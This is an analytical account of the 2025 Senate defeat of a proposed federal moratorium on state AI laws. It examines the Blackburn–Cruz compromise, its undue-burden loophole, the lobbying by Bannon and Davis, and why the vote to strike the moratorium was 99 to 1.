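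Even here the outcome would have depended on how a court read "disproportionate", which nobody could have known in advance. If the court compared the burden on AI with the burden on other technology, the toolmaker rule would probably have failed, since nearly all the tools it covers now use AI. If the court compared the burden with the law's purpose, Tennessee had a decent case, because the rule covers only tools whose primary purpose is copying particular people, not general-purpose music generators. The clause's reference to the law's purpose gives this second reading some support.

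Based on the analysis in *Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium* (Arnold and Bullock, 2025), a voice-cloning company could have used the moratorium against a state's lawsuit in two ways. If the company expected a state to sue, it could have asked a federal court to declare that the moratorium barred the suit. If the state had already sued, the company could have raised the moratorium as a defence, and a company from another state could have moved the case to federal court.

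The ELVIS Act adds a complication because singers or their record labels usually bring the lawsuits. Under the moratorium, no participating state "may enforce" its AI laws, and it is not obvious that a singer's lawsuit counts as enforcement by Tennessee. The drafters seem to have thought that private suits could count, since they exempted common law, which people mostly enforce by suing one another.

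Skrmetti, Tennessee's attorney general, had foreseen this sort of dispute at the press conference on 18 June. He said his office "would have an argument under the exception" in cases like those over software that landlords and meat producers had allegedly used to fix prices, but that the companies would have arguments too. The burden test would have given the companies another argument.

### Children, social media and broadband

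Child safety laws faced the same difficulty, sometimes in a worse form. Insurance Journal reports that Texas, Cruz's state, had approved a law against using AI to create child pornography or to encourage self-harm. The list of exemptions included the law's subject matter, but a law that applies only to AI is hard to call generally applicable, and its whole burden falls on AI.

Cantwell's main objection was that the amendment would protect social media companies from lawsuits. She called it "Section 230 on steroids", after the federal law that shields websites from most claims over what their users post. Her press release said the amendment would affect thousands of pending cases. Dozens of state attorneys general were suing Meta over features they said were designed to addict teenagers, and families were suing TikTok and Snapchat over the deaths of their children.

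Many of these cases are about recommendation algorithms, which Cochrane had warned the moratorium might cover. In a state that had taken the money, a company could therefore have argued, as a new defence, that changing its feed was an undue burden. But a court could have rejected that defence, so "shield" is too strong. Cantwell also said that parents and school districts would have to prove that a law imposed no undue burden, and the coalition made the same claim about states in its letter. The clause does not specify who would have to prove it.

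Cantwell's warning about robocalls was weaker. Arkansas has restricted automatic dialling machines since 1981, and she argued that the moratorium would block such laws because they treat machines differently from human callers. A machine that dials through a list of numbers is far from AI as ordinarily understood, though the bill's definitions were loose enough to allow this kind of claim.

The populists attacked the same weak point as the Democrats. Davis and Bannon told *War Room* listeners that technology lobbyists had put in a "semi-truck sized" loophole that would end legal protections for children and creators, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Markey File Amendment to Strip AI Moratorium from GOP Reconciliation Bill*. The loophole was real, though not every company could have used it. Davis and Bannon's accusation is not evidence that lobbyists wrote it.

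Bannon also objected to the shorter term, because he thought five years was long enough for the companies to get what they wanted. The coalition doubted that the moratorium would end after five years, warning that temporary federal moratoria tend to become permanent. The letter gave no example, but the Internet Tax Freedom Act, the precedent that Thierer and Cruz liked to cite, is a good one. Congress repeatedly extended the act's original three-year ban and made it permanent in 2016.

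The amendment also did not resolve the broadband dispute. Bullock and Arnold found that it did not change the Commerce Department's power to take back a state's existing grant, or the likelihood that companies could sue to enforce the moratorium themselves. The Center for American Progress still saw some risk for states that declined the new money, because the bill described the $500 million as "in addition to" the programme's other funds and so might tie the condition to all of them.

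Commerce Secretary Lutnick praised the deal on Monday 30 June as a "pragmatic compromise". But many of the people it was supposed to help rejected it. Songwriters of North America called it "far too tech industry-friendly at the expense of the very creators" the industry depends on. Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, complained that the senators had written the new language without consulting it and released it late at night. The Music Artists Coalition, the Institute for Family Studies and several groups of bereaved parents also signed the coalition's letter, which asked senators to strike the moratorium entirely. Late that evening Blackburn said the language was "not acceptable to those who need these protections the most", according to Axios (2025).

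## Why did the deal collapse, and why was the vote 99 to 1?

On the morning of Monday 30 June Cruz seemed to have the votes. Hawley and Paul opposed him, but with Blackburn's support he could have as many as 51 of the Senate's 53 Republicans, and Vice President Vance could break a tie. Twenty hours later the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. The most detailed account of those hours is Nguyen's, which relies heavily on what Bannon and Davis said afterwards.

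At 8 a.m. Davis phoned Bannon and asked for the first hour of that day's *War Room*. Bannon had thought the matter was settled, since a deal that satisfied Blackburn would presumably satisfy his audience. Davis told him the compromise was "actually worse than the original". Bannon agreed, and the two men and their guests spent hours urging viewers to contact their senators. Davis later said that 3,000 people had made 9,000 contacts, an average of 90 per senator, or about 170 if they contacted only Republicans. A Senate office would notice that many calls, but the number is modest compared with Davis's boast that "we lit up their Senate switchboards, all day and all night".

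After Davis went off the air, Bannon spoke to Blackburn by phone. By his account, he promised her his audience's support and said, "don't think you have to compromise". At 2 p.m. a Republican-connected lobbyist texted Nguyen that Blackburn would apparently offer an amendment to remove the moratorium. Around 6 p.m. Bannon announced on air that she had left the deal, while a Republican aide was still telling reporters that she was in it.

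Blackburn confirmed it at 8 p.m., saying the provision "could allow Big Tech to continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives", according to MeriTalk's *Senate overwhelmingly strikes AI regulation moratorium from bill*. She added that Congress could not block state laws until it had passed its own, such as the Kids Online Safety Act. She had taken the same position in May, before she began bargaining with Cruz.

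An hour later she filed amendment 2814, with Cantwell as cosponsor. Its whole text was "Strike section 40012", which was the section containing the moratorium. Then Susan Collins of Maine, one of the more moderate Republicans, signed on. Cruz was still hopeful at about 10 p.m. and told a reporter, "The night is young."

### The fourth Republican

The Senate's 47 Democrats (including two independents who sit with them) plus Blackburn, Hawley and Paul made 50 votes, one short, because a tie defeats an amendment unless the vice president votes for it. Three other amendments, on school vouchers, aviation safety and the White House budget office, failed 50 to 50 in the same session, according to the Congressional Record's *Daily Digest* (2025). Vance had said he could "go both ways" on the moratorium, but it is hard to imagine him casting the deciding vote against something White House advisers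 had promoted.

A 50–50 tie would also have helped Cruz because the five-year compromise was an amendment, and Vance could have voted it into the bill. If the compromise and Blackburn's amendment had both failed, the ten-year version would have stayed, because it was already in the bill. Blackburn therefore took a risk when she gave up the deal, unless she already expected a fourth Republican to join her. With Collins as the fourth, the count became 51 to 49 for removal.

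This assumes that every Democrat would have voted to strike. A few days earlier, The Texas Tribune (2025) had reported only that "most" of them appeared to support doing so. But the assumption is fairly safe, because Democrats voted together on most of the contested amendments that night, and Cantwell, their senior member on the Commerce Committee, was leading the effort.

Lisa Murkowski of Alaska was probably a fifth Republican. The Congressional Record lists her as a cosponsor of Blackburn's amendment. It does not give the time she signed on, so she may have done so after the result was certain, but she had sided with Democrats on other amendments during the session. Rick Scott and Kevin Cramer had also voiced concerns about the moratorium, and Ron Johnson had thought ten years might be too long. Counting generously, eight Republicans had doubts about it, four of whom had clearly committed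 to removing it.

Cruz later told the Senate that the compromise "would have passed easily" if Blackburn had kept to it. It might have passed, but not easily. Even with her vote, he had at most 51 Republicans. If Collins and Murkowski had opposed the five-year version too, he would have had 49 and lost. Neither senator had to vote on that version, so nobody can be sure what they would have done.

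### Cruz gives up

Cruz rose to speak at 4:04 a.m. on Tuesday, according to the Senate Press Gallery's log (2025). He called up the compromise in Blackburn's name and then withdrew it. According to the Congressional Record (2025), he said many senators would rather not have to take a position on the question and suggested that the Senate adopt Blackburn's amendment by voice vote. In a voice vote, senators call out "aye" or "no" together, and the Senate does not record how each one voted.

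Instead of accepting Cruz's suggestion, Blackburn asked for a roll call. Voting opened at 4:09 and the result came at 4:24, with 99 senators in favour of striking the section and 1 against (record vote 363). Cruz's suggestion would also have ended the moratorium, but without a 99 to 1 count.

By then Cruz, the moratorium's sponsor, had abandoned it, and he voted to strike it. Other Republicans could not have saved it by voting to keep it, and opponents could have used that vote against them in the next campaign. Woolf quotes one explanation of the collapse: "Everyone sort of realised that the votes weren't there."

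Nguyen reads too much into the 52 Republican votes by treating them as a show of the populists' power, since one of them was Cruz's. The four Republicans who had committed to opposing the moratorium before Cruz gave up are a much better measure of the revolt. The 52 votes do show that almost no Republican thought the moratorium worth defending with a symbolic vote, and that few can have feared punishment from the White House for letting it go.

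The senators were also voting on the ten-year version, although most of the argument that day had been about the five-year one. Blackburn and Cruz's amendment would have replaced section 40012 with their compromise, but Cruz withdrew it, so the section remained as it stood in the main Republican text. The Congressional Record's *Daily Digest* (2025) for Saturday 28 June shows that the Senate had taken up that text by then, the day before the deal. *Senate Overwhelmingly Votes to Strike AI State Law Moratorium* (2025), from the privacy group EPIC, also describes the provision that was struck as a ten-year one. A senator who would have accepted a pause of five years but not ten could therefore consistently vote to strike it.

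Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the only vote against removing the moratorium, and his reason is unclear. He had announced his retirement that weekend after falling out with Trump over the budget bill. Two days before the vote, he said that leaving gave him the "pure freedom to call balls and strikes as I see fit", according to the Daily Caller News Foundation. He was speaking generally, so the remark explains why he could ignore his party but not why he wanted to keep the moratorium. He probably wasn't acting out of loyalty to Trump, because he went on to vote against the whole bill.

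### Trump's silence

Before the deal collapsed, supporters of the moratorium expected Trump's authority to hold the party together. One told the Daily Caller News Foundation in late June that few Republicans were "eager to defy President Trump" and that the White House was involved. Thierer told Nguyen on Monday afternoon that many Republicans feared a primary challenge if they opposed Trump's priorities.

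But Trump never publicly asked them to keep it. Nguyen reports a rumour that he would issue a statement at 1 a.m., which would have let Republicans say they were voting for the president's agenda. No statement had come by 3 a.m., and the remaining Republicans gave up at around 4 a.m.

What Trump thought in private is harder to establish, because the evidence comes from two people who wanted opposite results. Cruz told the Senate that he had spoken to Trump "last night" and that the president had called the compromise "a terrific agreement". IAPP's *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law as compromise falls through* also reports the remark. Cruz was speaking at four in the morning, so "last night" could mean Monday evening or Sunday, when the deal was new and Blackburn still supported it. Davis told AP that he had texted Trump and advised him to stay neutral, despite what Davis called significant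 pressure from Sacks, Lutnick and Cruz.

Both men may be telling the truth. Trump could have praised the deal to Cruz and then declined to fight for it once it was in trouble. Neither account shows that Davis's advice was the reason.

Trump had a strong reason to stay out of it anyway. He wanted the bill passed by 4 July, and it had almost no votes to spare. When the Senate passed it at noon on Tuesday, Collins, Paul and Tillis voted no, and Vance had to break a 50–50 tie. In the House, Greene was still threatening to vote against any version that contained the moratorium. A public quarrel with Blackburn and Hawley over a $500 million fund would have put Trump's tax cuts at risk for something he had never made a priority in public. Asked about Sacks's reaction after the vote, the White House told AP only that Trump was "fully supportive" of the bill as the Senate had passed it.

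A statement from Trump could have saved the moratorium, but probably would not have. He had little influence over Collins and Paul, who were about to vote against his main bill. He would have had to persuade Hawley, who had promised for weeks to kill the provision, or Blackburn, who would have been changing her mind for the second time in a day. A tie required one convert, or two if Murkowski was already committed to removing the moratorium. The statement would almost certainly have narrowed the margin, because it would have given most Republicans a reason to vote against removal.

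### What changed Blackburn's mind?

Cruz might well have won if Blackburn had kept to the deal, so explaining the defeat means explaining her reversal. Bannon and Davis claim credit for it. Republican staff and conservative technology lobbyists who were trying to count votes that day told Nguyen the same. Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute agreed that "it basically went down the way Mike Davis and Steve Bannon describe".

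The lobbyists' testimony deserves more weight than Bannon's, since they lost and had nothing to gain by flattering him. But lobbyists are also more comfortable blaming a talk show than admitting that the amendment was badly written. Blackburn's spokeswoman, Audrey Cook, disputed that Bannon had persuaded the senator to back out. That denial does not settle much either, because few senators would want to admit that a podcaster had changed their mind.

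Transformer instead attributes the collapse to the deal's wording. Citing Politico, it reports that Blackburn had agreed to the deal partly because she thought doing so would make Cruz more likely to advance her Kids Online Safety Act. Bullock and Arnold published their analysis of the wording late on Sunday, and various advocacy groups took it to Senate leaders on Monday. Transformer concludes that Blackburn backed out only when it became clear that the exemptions might not protect the laws she cared about.

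Her statements support this. On the Senate floor she said there had been "problems with the language", and on Monday night she had called it unacceptable to "those who need these protections the most". Groups representing those people had been telling her the same thing all day. Common Sense Media and Songwriters of North America had rejected the compromise, and Americans for Responsible Innovation warned that its loophole would catch "even the ELVIS Act", according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment*. Blackburn had made the deal to protect children and musicians, so she had little reason to defend it once their representatives opposed it.

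The two accounts overlap more than either suggests. When Davis told Bannon that the compromise was worse than the original, he was repeating what critics of the burden test were already arguing. A change in Blackburn's wording is also slight evidence that the populists influenced how she presented her decision. On Sunday she had said the deal would protect "kids, creators, and other vulnerable individuals", but by Monday night the third group had become "conservatives", which matches Davis's list of victims. Still, complaints that technology companies silence conservatives were common, so she could have got the word elsewhere.

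Blackburn has also pointed to opposition from the states. In her floor speech she regretted that the compromise had not protected the governors, legislators and attorneys general who had objected. A week later she cited the letters from the attorneys general and the Republican governors in *On AI, Congress Just Provided a Huge Win*. But both letters were public before she agreed to the deal on 29 June, so they cannot by themselves explain why she abandoned it on the 30th. They better explain why her Republican colleagues were so ready to drop the moratorium, since many of them would have been voting against their own governor.

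Cruz blamed "outside interests", including the Chinese government, California governor Gavin Newsom, teachers' union leader Randi Weingarten and "transgender groups". PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* notes that he left out the Republican governors, attorneys general and state legislators. He also left out Bannon and Davis. Outside groups did help to defeat him, but Blackburn was unlikely to change her vote to please Newsom. Cruz seems to have been trying to blame the left, even though the colleagues he was addressing knew that a Republican had abandoned the deal.

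The Democrats supplied 47 of the 51 votes needed, and without them the Republican revolt would have failed in the Senate. But they had opposed the moratorium throughout, so their votes do not explain what changed on Monday. The most likely explanation is that the flaws in the wording, and the reaction of the groups it was meant to protect, made the deal hard for Blackburn to defend, while Bannon and Davis made defending it politically risky. It is much less clear whether she would have abandoned the deal without their campaign.

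Republicans also opposed later attempts at preemption, which suggests that their opposition did not depend on one day of phone calls. Inside Privacy's *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium for now* reports that Brett Guthrie, the Republican chairman of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, promised within days of the vote to keep working for it. In November 2025 the House majority leader, Steve Scalise, suggested attaching it to a defence bill, and Cruz again vocally supported preemption. Fortune's *Top Republicans reject Trump proposal to ban state AI regulation* (2025) reports that Ron DeSantis called the defence-bill plan "an insult to voters" and Sarah Huckabee Sanders told Congress to drop it. Bannon also remained opposed. When he and other Trump allies called for the vetting of AI models in May 2026, Axios found that the prevailing view in the White House was still that it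 should overturn most state AI laws, which suggests that it had not yet done so. Blackburn's opposition was always conditional, so a bill that combined preemption with the Kids Online Safety Act and the NO FAKES Act would be a harder test of the alliance than the defence bill was.
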